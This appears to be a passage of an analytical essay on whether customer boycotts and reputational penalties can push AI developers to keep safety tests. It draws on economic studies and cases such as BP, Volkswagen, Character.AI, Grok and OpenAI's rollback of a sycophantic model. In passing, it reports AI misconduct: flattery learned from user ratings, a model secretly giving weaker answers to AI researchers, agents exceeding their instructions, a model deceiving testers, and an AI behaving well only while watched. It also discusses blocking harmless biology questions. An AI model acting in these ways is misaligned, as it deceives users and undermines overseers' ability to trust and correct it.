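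Her employer is choosing a bigger bundle than she is. A firm that buys AI from the company that already runs its email, documents or cloud servers is choosing one supplier for all of them. It also has to consider security, administrative controls and the cost of retraining staff, as Nordqvist notes. There is little direct evidence on how often such ties stop a firm from changing developers. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed business leaders for *Contested Ground* and found that firms tend to use several AI providers, probably because they fear becoming dependent on one. Three of the four researchers are consultants, and the survey may reflect leaders' intentions more than their firms' actual contracts. But Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which similarly found that most organizations use several models at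 once.

If a business customer does leave, the developer loses more than when a consumer does. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a survey in which companies that sell ordinary software to businesses kept a median of 91% of their revenue from existing customers in 2025, but warns that the survey and the card data are not directly comparable. If AI contracts lasted as long, the developer would lose about ten years of payments from each business customer that left, compared with 15 months for the steadiest consumers. A purchasing manager can also write a safety requirement into the contract, which an individual cannot do. This separates the safety record from the rest of the package, and one contract may cover thousands of employees.

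Many people never choose a developer at all. Lisa describes how Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search at the start of 2026. Someone who wanted to punish Google for cutting corners in testing Gemini might have to change her email address. So far, though, the evidence suggests that people stay more out of habit than because switching is hard. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to split their tasks between assistants, at 38%, but they also reported the lowest barriers to switching. Habit can also be strong when an assistant isn't tied to email. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Some of that gap may be because people who were unhappy with another tool are harder to please.

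### When every developer cuts the same corner

If only some developers drop a safety test, a customer who objects can hope to find a product that is nearly as good from a developer that kept it. If every developer drops the test, the only clean choice is to use none of their products. Another Spanish survey experiment put voters in a comparable position. Respondents punished a corrupt candidate when a clean one was available, even if the corrupt one was very appealing in other respects. When all the candidates were corrupt, respondents were much more willing to tolerate corruption, although they could easily have chosen nobody.

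When no candidate is clean, voters can still prefer the less dishonest one. Mares and Visconti (2019), in *Voting for the lesser evil*, designed a conjoint experiment in Romania to study such elections, using candidates with different histories of dishonest conduct. AI customers could likewise favor the developer that cuts fewer corners, but they couldn't use that choice to punish a shortcut that all the leading companies take, such as weakening their pledges to pause.

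Some people would give up AI chatbots for little money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) asked people how much money they would want to go without chatbots for a month. The median was $11.40, so half would have done it for less than the price of a typical subscription. The mean was $124.50 because a minority wanted far more. Frequent users wanted the most, and people who used AI at work or paid for it also wanted more than others. The people who would find it easiest to abstain are therefore those whose absence would cost the companies least.

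When every developer skips the same safety tests, though, one of them could profit by restoring them. Suppose three developers each have yearly revenue of $20 billion, and all of them skip a $300 million round of tests. If 2% of customers would rather buy from a company that runs the tests, the first to restore them could win 2% of its rivals' combined revenue, or $800 million a year, leaving it $500 million ahead after paying for the tests. If its rivals then restored their own tests to win the customers back, the gain would disappear, but all three models would be tested.

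Customers would have to believe that the tests were real. The tested model would have to match its rivals in everything else, or bundling would keep the 2% from switching. And the developer would have to delay its release until the tests were finished, while rivals launched first and drew away the customers who switch whenever a new model appears.

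## When the people harmed are not the customers

A customer choosing between whole packages has a selfish reason to care about some safety shortcuts but not others. If a developer skips testing for leaks of private conversations, her own conversations may leak. But catastrophic risks, as the first section noted, fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. Economists have measured how much this difference matters by comparing what companies lose when they wrong people they deal with to what they lose when they wrong strangers.

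### What a scandal costs a company

A reputational penalty is the loss a company suffers, apart from fines and damages, because others deal with it less or on worse terms. In the usual economic theory, people impose this penalty to protect themselves. When customers learn that their bank has been selling bad pensions, they expect it to cheat them too, so they move their money. Investors who learn that it hid losses want a higher return for the risk that it will mislead them again. But if they learn that the bank laundered a dictator's money, customers and investors have no reason to expect worse treatment themselves, and so no selfish reason to deal with it differently.

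Researchers usually estimate the penalty from share prices. They predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news, given how the whole market moved. The gap between the actual return and the predicted one is the abnormal return,

AR = R − (α + β × M),

where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market (α = 0, β = 1.5). If it falls by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −3.5%. A company worth $10 billion has then lost $350 million. If investors expect fines, damages and clean-up to cost $300 million, the remaining $50 million is the reputational penalty.

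*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their shares fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties cost. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value but shares lost only 0.62%, leaving no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss looked reputational, but that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their earlier work had attributed over 90% of the cost of committing fraud to lost reputation, because fraud harms people the company trades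 with.

The pollution cases came from a single newspaper, which probably favored dramatic stories, and they all predate social media. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with more recent cases. Share prices fell less than in the earlier study, and the reputational penalties were still insignificant on average.

The reputational damage from American scandals is hard to measure because the news comes out in stages, from the first rumor of an investigation to the last private lawsuit. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where financial regulators used to announce a case and its fine together, only after finishing the case, and shareholder lawsuits were practically unknown. Of 341 announcements between 2001 and January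 2011, they kept 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked to the press and gave the full cost of the penalty. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but all of it came from cases in which the company had wronged people it dealt with.

| Whom the company wronged | Number of cases | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% |
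| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but 14 cases are too few to show that wronging third parties costs a company nothing. The results vary so much that a true loss of about 2% would also fit the data. Seven of the 14 companies had only failed to report transactions properly, which has no obvious victim, and investors might react differently to a company that had put thousands of lives at risk. The pollution studies are better evidence on this point because they cover many more cases and the harm was easier to see.

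In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should penalize wrongs to third parties much more heavily than wrongs to customers and investors. They also found that larger companies suffered smaller reputational losses relative to their size, so these losses may only weakly deter the biggest AI developers even from wronging customers.

### BP's customers after the oil spill

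Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do, so it helps to look at customers too. In April 2010 an explosion sank the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well leaked an estimated 205.8 million gallons of oil. The gasoline at BP's stations was as good as before, so drivers had no selfish reason to avoid it. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) compared, before and after the spill, BP stations in the United States with other brands' stations in areas without BP stations. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all stations, such as the price of crude oil.

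In the first month after the spill, BP stations' prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to other stations' prices, or about 18% of the typical retail markup of 16.3 cents. Over the five months before officials declared the well dead, the fall averaged 1.1 cents. During those months, BP stations sold 4.2% less to holders of a fuel card that businesses give their drivers, the only customers whose purchases the researchers could see. The drop in sales peaked at 7.5% in June, when Google searches for "oil spill" also peaked. Prices recovered after September, though sales remained lower.

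Drivers therefore punished BP for harming strangers, which self-protection cannot explain. Barrage and colleagues note that this punishment is puzzling in the same way as voting, because no single driver can affect what BP does. They cite laboratory experiments suggesting that people find punishing wrongdoers satisfying in itself.

But the punishment was modest. At the usual markup, a station selling 100,000 gallons a month earns $16,300 before its other costs. If all its customers reacted as the card holders did, it would have earned about $14,600 a month during the spill, or 11% less. The hypothetical AI developer would have to lose 20% of its revenue for half a year to be deterred, so losing 4.2% of its customers for five months would not be enough. In contrast, BP agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the US government's criminal case alone.

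BP had also cut corners. A national commission concluded that many of the decisions by BP and its contractors that made the blowout more likely had "clearly saved those companies significant time (and money)". Drivers did not penalize BP for these decisions until the well exploded.

From 2000 to 2008 BP advertised itself as an environmentally responsible company under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and by 2008 a third of people in one survey considered it a green brand. Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell less in areas that had seen more of this advertising, although it could have made the backlash worse by giving customers more reason to feel deceived.

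BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers looked for something that affected the amount of advertising but not people's opinion of BP. They used the number of elections each area held during the campaign. Election dates are fixed by law, and areas with more elections saw fewer BP advertisements, because political advertisements take up space that companies would otherwise buy. Advertising protected BP most in places where many people drove hybrid cars or supported environmental groups. The study found no clear effect on card holders' purchases, and it covers only one company's campaign.

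Barrage and colleagues suggest that the advertising made customers more likely to blame the spill on bad luck than on carelessness. If so, a developer with a reputation for caution might lose fewer customers after an accident, even if it had cut corners. The earlier suggestion that such a reputation makes a developer more vulnerable to news of skipped tests could still be true, because a company can't blame bad luck for its own decision to skip a test.

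### Volkswagen after 2015

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. American regulators made this public in September 2015. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the company had to compensate car buyers in the United States, Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain. The extra fumes harmed anyone who breathed them, but Volkswagen had also deceived its customers, so the theory allows for some reputational penalty as well as the legal one.

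Volkswagen lost 46% of its market value, or $42.5 billion, in two months, according to Fortune (2020). The company later put the total cost of the emissions scandal at more than €30 billion, or about $34 billion, DW reported. If investors had foreseen that cost, it would have accounted for about four-fifths of the fall, leaving roughly a fifth for reputation and everything else. This estimate is rough because investors in 2015 had to guess the cost, and the fall includes ordinary market movements.

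Customers seem to have reacted much less than investors. Euronews' *Toyota loses out to Volkswagen as world's top carmaker* (2017) reported that Volkswagen sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, 3.8% more than in 2015, and that its sales rose by 4% in Europe. Much of the growth came from China, where the company sold almost no diesels (Fortune, 2017). Sales there rose by 12.2% to almost four million, an increase of more than 400,000 vehicles. Worldwide sales rose by only about 380,000, so sales outside China probably fell by around 1%. Volkswagen may also have had to lower its prices to sell that many cars, as BP's stations did.

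### Who bears the harm from AI

AI can harm its users, strangers they target, or the public at large. The theory implies that a developer would lose far more customers over some of these harms than over others.

| Who bears the harm | Examples | Does cancelling protect the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A chatbot encourages self-harm; private conversations leak | Yes |
| Identifiable strangers | Someone makes sexualized images of a real person | No, because other users can still target her |
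| Everyone | An attack on power stations; a biological weapon; loss of human control over AI | No, because she stays exposed with everyone else |

The case for public pressure is stronger because the same flaw can harm both strangers and customers. An agent that ignores its limits might attack a stranger's software, as one did in the UK test of July 2026, or delete a customer's files. A customer who reads about the attack may fear for her own files and switch to another developer. Early signs that people are losing control of AI could therefore bring a reputational penalty even when the first victims are strangers.

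Biological misuse is different because customers may have no selfish reason to leave a developer whose model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. The model may be just as good at writing code or planning a vacation, and it may even refuse fewer harmless requests.

### Character.AI: harm to users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. It isn't a frontier developer, but its bankruptcy shows what can happen to an AI company accused of harming its own users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, and on October 12, 2026 it filed for bankruptcy.

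There is little sign that users left in large numbers, as the theory suggests they would. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's claim, in a court filing, to have "amassed a large and engaged user base". Two days after the bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly active users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company wanted a buyer and the attorneys general wanted to show how many people were at risk, so both had a reason to stress the size of the audience. A single figure also can't show whether the number of users had been falling.

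A user revolt was unlikely because the people most at risk were teenagers, who may not have recognized the danger, and the parents who did recognize it were not users. Most users probably paid nothing, so the company would have lost little revenue if they had left.

Courts and regulators played a clearer part. In its filing, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", for its failure to bring in enough cash. The word "potential" suggests that the company was worried about claims it might still have to pay, not ruined by judgments it had already paid. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also mentions significant revenue struggles, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

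Investors' reluctance to put in more money probably turned Character.AI from a struggling company into a bankrupt one. A startup that spends more than it earns survives only while someone keeps funding it, and new investors in Character.AI risked seeing their money go to settle old claims. This is an inference, because the company's explanation does not mention investors refusing to fund it. In December 2026 Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of the $1 billion at which investors had once valued the company. The scandal hurt the owners far more than the product, since the service will keep running.

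Character.AI had one main product and did not earn enough to cover its costs. A frontier developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could pay the same families the same compensation and continue operating.

### Grok: harm to strangers

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X.

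Grok's customers included the people doing the harm. Some of them used the product because its safeguards were weak, so fixing those safeguards risked driving them away. BP's and Volkswagen's customers, by contrast, gained little from the misconduct except perhaps a lower price. The Grok scandal could therefore have brought in more users than it drove away.

The available figures show no fall in use. Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from about 14% in December 2025 to about 18% in January 2026. This doesn't prove that the scandal attracted users, because Grok's share had been rising quickly for a year and might have risen faster without the scandal. Some people who disapproved may have left while others joined. But any boycott that took place did not stop the growth.

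Governments acted within days. On January 9 X limited Grok's image tool in replies to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On January 12 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X. On January 14 California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI, and X said the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

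The order of events suggests that governments forced the changes, though X may also have worried about advertisers and app stores. Limiting the tool to subscribers fits this reading, because a company afraid of losing its paying customers would not normally let only them keep a feature they hated. Public anger still mattered, because ministers and regulators were responding to it. The victims were also easy to identify and could show the picture when they complained, which the future victims of a biological weapon cannot do.

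### When punishment comes too late

Harms that fall on everyone pose problems beyond the lack of a selfish motive. Some of the worst are irreversible. They are also rare, so most shortcuts cause no visible accident.

Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and one that skips its tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The careless developer still has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If a customer starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe would lower her estimate that it is careless only from 50% to 49.8%.

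The prospect of punishment could still deter the company, even though the punishment itself would come too late for the victims. But the punishment has to be large enough to make up for being unlikely, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the hypothetical developer is worth $200 billion, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Skipping the tests saves the developer $300 million a year and raises the yearly chance of disaster by about 1 in 1,000.

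| Expected yearly effect of skipping the tests | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saving to the company | $300 million |
| Loss to the company, if a catastrophe would destroy it | $200 million |
| Harm to the world | $1 billion |

In this example, which uses invented figures, the company gains $100 million a year by skipping the tests, although skipping them costs the world more than three times as much as it saves. Angrier customers would not change the result, because the calculation already includes customers and the courts taking everything the company owns. A more valuable company would have more to lose, but its executives might also give less weight to a disaster that could happen long after they have left. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be nobody left to punish the company.

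Customers can also learn from ordinary accidents in a way they cannot from catastrophes. Someone who gets food poisoning can avoid that restaurant, and her review warns others. The first engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before customers could react.

#### Near misses

One reply is that catastrophes rarely come without warning. Small accidents, failed attacks and bad test results are much more common, and customers can punish developers for them. Suppose that each year a careless developer has a 10% chance of a serious near miss that its customers hear about, and a careful one has almost no chance. If each near miss cost the developer $1 billion, or 5% of a year's revenue, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. Together with the $200 million from the risk of a catastrophe, that would cancel out the saving from skipping the tests.

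This is a more realistic target than a loss of 20% of revenue for half a year, but it requires people to treat a near miss as a warning. They may instead see it as proof that the safeguards worked, or as bad luck. BP's advertising seems to have led some drivers to see the oil spill as bad luck. Companies may also hide near misses, as they may hide shortcuts.

Near misses reveal some dangers better than others. AI agents exceed their instructions often enough for evaluators to count the cases. But a terrorist who fails to build a weapon with a chatbot's help may never be noticed, and an AI system that people are about to lose control of might behave well while it is being watched.

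#### Customers who care about strangers

Another reply is that customers may care about strangers and leave as soon as they learn that a company has skipped a test, without waiting for an accident. In the example above, about 1.25 million subscribers paying $20 a month would have to leave for a year to cost the company the $300 million it saved. If their leaving persuaded it to run the tests, they would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, or $800 for each person who left. Leaving for a year would cost $24 for a customer whose chatbot is worth only $2 a month more to her than its closest rival.

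Spread over eight billion people, however, the same $1 billion comes to about 12 cents each. Selfish customers would not give up $24 for that, but customers who care even a little about strangers might, if they were confident that enough others would join them and that the company would respond. If only 100,000 people left, they would lose a better product and change nothing.

BP's drivers show that such customers exist, but they may be few or willing to give up little. After one of the largest oil spills in history, which was in the news for months, sales to the fuel-card customers fell by 4.2%, although drivers could often get the same product at another station. These drivers were reacting to a spill that had already happened, whereas AI customers who want to prevent a catastrophe would have to react as strongly to a missing test report, with no pictures of the damage.

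## How companies respond, and when pressure makes products less safe

Even if enough customers react to worry a developer, they don't get to choose what it does next. They want it to run the test it skipped. The company mainly wants the anger to stop, and running the test may not be the cheapest way to stop it. It has four main options:

- Repairing the fault: the company changes the conduct that people objected to.
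- Changing the wording: it describes or announces the conduct differently but carries on with it.
- Waiting: it carries on until people lose interest.
- Hiding more: it releases less information, so that people have less to object to.

Only a repair counts as discipline. Hiding more can leave the public worse off than if nobody had complained.

### Repairs

Companies do repair faults, sometimes within days. In 2024, Google changed its search answers, and OpenAI dropped the exit clauses that silenced departing staff. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some of its severance agreements, and it backed off after people criticized OpenAI. One company's scandal changed another's conduct, as the deterrence theory predicts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also cite Apple. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential recordings from Siri, its voice assistant.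 Apple apologized and from then on reviewed recordings only from people who had opted in.

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it fixed one product after users complained. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the users were right. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

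OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, and the update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it and the company had no specific test for flattery.

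After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems like deception or an unhealthy personality block a release, even when trial users were happy. If it kept those promises, public complaints changed its release process as well as the model. But OpenAI mentions user feedback and its own monitoring, not lost subscriptions, so the episode is weak evidence that cancelling works. Customers had also helped cause the problem by pressing thumbs-up when the chatbot agreed with them.

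### New wording, waiting and hiding

Anthropic's response to a scandal in June 2026 falls between a repair and a change of wording. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph disclosed that when users asked for help developing cutting-edge AI, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers without telling them. Its limits on cybersecurity and biology came with a visible notice. Researchers and developers were furious, and by the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the hidden limits visible (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune).

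Anthropic kept the limits but disclosed them, which addressed the objections to secrecy but not the objections to the limits themselves. In his blog post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought that dropping this category of refusals altogether would have been much better. OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract, which the next section covers, raises the same question of whether new wording changed the company's conduct.

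Companies can also wait for disapproval to pass, which leaves less of a record. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Three years later, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that the heads of the AI companies had not changed their message. Google also, in effect, waited for at least a week when it promised a "forthcoming" model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If most boycotts fade within two or three weeks, as Liaukonytė found, waiting is often sensible for a company.

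Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, cite Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, as an example of a company hiding information. In 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise left key details of the dragging out of its report to California's regulators, and the full severity emerged only after outsiders looked into it. People do not hear about hiding that succeeds, so nearly all documented cases are failures like this one, and the practice is probably more common than the record suggests.

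### How 43 disputes ended

The Cruise dispute is one of 43 that Pi and colleagues studied. In each, identifiable people made specific demands of the companies or public bodies responsible for an AI system. The organizations usually resisted at first. Some denied responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. Others played down the harm, disputed people's right to challenge them, defended the system as fairer than human judgment or kept its workings secret. Some made small concessions and put off the other demands. The disputes ended in very different ways.

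| Outcome | Example | What made it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for the people harmed | Air Canada compensated a customer whom its chatbot had misled | People could trace the harm to one organization |
| Repair or withdrawal of the system | The UK government withdrew an algorithm that graded school exams in 2020 | Public pressure, and an easy alternative |
| Wider reform | Character.AI restricted chats for minors | Long pressure from several groups, and favorable politics |
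| Little or no change | AI developers ignored the 2023 letter asking for a pause | A broad demand, weak enforcement or harm that was hard to trace |

Comparing the cases is more useful than counting them. The number in each row would not show how often pressure works, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for their variety, stopped when new ones no longer added anything, and could include only disputes that had become public.

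Four disputes ended within the year they began: those over the British exam grades, a Stanford University algorithm that decided which staff got Covid vaccines first, a chatbot run by an eating disorder charity, and the chatbot Lee-Luda. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could tie it to a particular decision, and the organization had an easy alternative. Three other disputes, including the one over the pause letter, brought no change despite publicity and well-organized opponents. In those, the harm had not yet happened, and the demand threatened something central to the organization.

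A demand that frontier developers slow down to prevent a catastrophe is weak in two ways, because the harm is still in the future and the remedy is expensive. A demand that they publish a missing system card has only the first weakness, because publishing the card costs little.

### When customers want the riskier product

Customer pressure can also make a company less careful. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. By August 10, Altman had promised to bring the model back, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI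 restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported its return three days later. Altman said OpenAI would consider usage in deciding how long to keep it.

Three months earlier, after the flattery episode, OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance on a chatbot as a safety concern. Some of the people who won GPT-4o back had become over-reliant on it in this way. Altman had described GPT-5 simply as a better model, and OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, so customers did not clearly overturn a safeguard. But if OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to protect these users, they would probably have been just as angry, and the company would have faced the same threat of cancellations.

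Their protest succeeded because it had nearly every advantage that a protest about safety testing lacks. Users noticed the change as soon as they opened the app, knew who had made it, and had lost something themselves. They wanted one thing, which OpenAI could restore in days. A customer who objects to a skipped biology test has to learn about it from someone else, and she will see no difference in her chatbot if the company gives in.

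#### Refused questions

A filter that refuses too many harmless requests also annoys customers directly. Anthropic expected this when it launched Fable 5. Its assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmless research often looks like dangerous research. Scientists developing a vaccine, for example, may need to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch and sent them to a less capable model, so people asking about their lab results often got a worse answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

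Vercel runs a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of spending on the service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Customers' reaction to Fable 5's refusals can explain little of Anthropic's fall, because a US export-control order forced the company to take the model offline on June 12, three days after its launch, and it did not return until July 1.

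July is a better test, because Fable 5 was available all month and Anthropic did not relax the biology filter until August 7. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service rose back to 65.1%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* estimates that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic also grew by 1.1 percentage points that month, to 43.5%, compared with 39.7% for OpenAI. The estimate is based on the spending records of companies that manage their expenses through Ramp.

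Businesses did use Fable 5 less than Ramp had expected. It made up only 6% of the tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies bill) that they bought from Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He did not test whether refusals played a part. The figures cover only businesses, few of which probably had biology questions, so they can't show how many biologists or individual subscribers left. Overall, though, there is no sign that the strict filter lost Anthropic much business. Customers choose a product as a whole, which protects a cautious developer too, since most who dislike one safeguard will stay for everything else.

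With the August update, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. A filter that has learned to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones can allow more harmless questions without allowing more dangerous ones. But Anthropic also reduced its safety margin, the questions it had blocked because they were close to dangerous ones. The only evidence that this was safe is Anthropic's own testing.

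### The candor problem

Anthropic's critics knew about the hidden limits on AI research only because Anthropic had disclosed them in a system card. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If it had left them out of the card, it might have avoided the scandal, because users could hardly have told a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary bad one. A company that publishes a troubling test result or a firm commitment gives its critics more to use than one that says nothing, so public anger after a disclosure can lead companies to disclose less.

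Suppose a developer finds that its new model sometimes deceives its testers. If it publishes the result, there is a 30% chance of a scandal that costs it $100 million, for an expected loss of $30 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the result leaks. A leak would cost $200 million because the cover-up would make the story worse, for an expected loss of $20 million. Saying nothing is therefore cheaper unless the chance of a leak exceeds 15%. Outside evaluators working inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, raise that chance. Customers can also encourage disclosure by reacting less harshly to bad news that a company reports about itself. If a scandal after publication cost $50 million, the expected loss from publishing would fall to $15 million, and publishing would be cheaper even with a 10% chance of a leak.

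The same problem affects commitments. The four developers that weakened their pause pledges drew criticism for it, but a company that never made a pledge avoids that criticism.

Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for better treatment of farm animals, raised this worry about an advertising campaign against AI companies' responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more dangerous. The advertisements quoted the companies' leaders saying that AI could go catastrophically wrong. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston argued that speaking openly about the danger and publishing a policy are both good, even if neither is enough. Punishing companies for doing these things could lead executives to keep quiet and companies to publish nothing, while drawing scrutiny towards those that had been honest. Johnston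 said that animal charities handle this differently. When the fried chicken chain Popeyes promised to treat its chickens better, Mercy For Animals publicly commended it, although there was probably still abuse in its supply chain. This showed other chains that progress would earn them praise.

One reply was that the campaigners were right to publicize what AI leaders believe, because the public may fairly ask why someone is building a technology he thinks might kill everyone. On this view, the companies had already betrayed the public's trust by building ever larger models, so there was no cooperation to reward. Johnston agreed that the public should know about the danger, but thought the advertisements were meant to hurt one company for publishing a weak policy.

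Another commenter saw almost no risk that the heads of AI companies would go quiet, because they would lose control of the public discussion if they did. The commenter wanted different organizations to give more praise and more punishment at the same time, and cited evidence that radical activists make moderate demands more acceptable. Johnston answered that radicals may help when they push on an issue in general, but not when they attack the moderate reform itself. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only spread the false belief that the reform was worthless, though it had nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering. The commenter was persuaded and retracted the earlier comment.

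Events since then have given some support to each side. AI leaders have kept speaking out. In April 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still warning of a serious employment crisis, although Altman called such talk "fear-based marketing". But written commitments have weakened, as the pause pledges show. Campaigners are unlikely to be the main cause, because some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors did, which suggests they were worried about falling behind.

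### Organized campaigns

Animal charities have built permanent organizations that press one company at a time to accept one demand, whereas boycotts usually depend on a burst of anger. The charities start with polite meetings and turn to protests and bad publicity if the company refuses. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare in ten years. Of the companies whose deadline for going cage-free had passed, 88%, or almost 1,000, had followed through. Bollard's employer had an interest in the campaigns' success, and the 88% leaves out companies that never made a promise. Even so, few attempts to change companies through public pressure have achieved as much.

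Supporters of similar campaigns against AI companies argue that the method has worked in very different fields. Campaigners against the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and campaigns probably led Starbucks to join Fair Trade schemes sooner. Supporters also say that AI has expert research groups and small protest groups, but has had few organizations in between that can keep up steady pressure on a particular company.

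A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal charity, doubted that the method would carry over. In this campaigner's experience, a company gives in when

cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ cost of giving in.

Switching to cage-free eggs raises the price of one ingredient by perhaps 10% or 20%, so a moderate campaign can easily cost a restaurant chain more than switching would. An AI company that falls behind its competitors may lose far more, and nobody can say how much. Google treated the arrival of rival chatbots as an emergency even though it had over 90% of the search market.

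One answer to this objection is that the race also makes AI companies easier to hurt. If a delay of a few months does them so much harm, a campaign that threatens to cause one has a lot of leverage. This argument made the former campaigner much less sure of the objection. But slowing one developer also helps its rivals, so a campaign against the most careful company could put a less careful one in the lead.

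For the hypothetical developer, skipping its tests was worth $300 million, or $600 million if an earlier release also won it new customers. A campaign that threatened an expected loss of $30 million would be far too weak to make the developer restore the tests. It could still win any demand that would cost the developer less than $30 million. Publishing the results of tests that the developer already runs would cost much less than that.

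### What makes a demand work

The most useful lesson from the animal campaigns may be to demand promises that outsiders can check. Food companies readily promised to care about animal welfare and strive to give their animals happy lives. They were much slower to promise to meet a named set of cage-free standards, because anyone could then catch them breaking the promise. An AI company will likewise promise to develop its models responsibly, and customers will have no way to show that it didn't.

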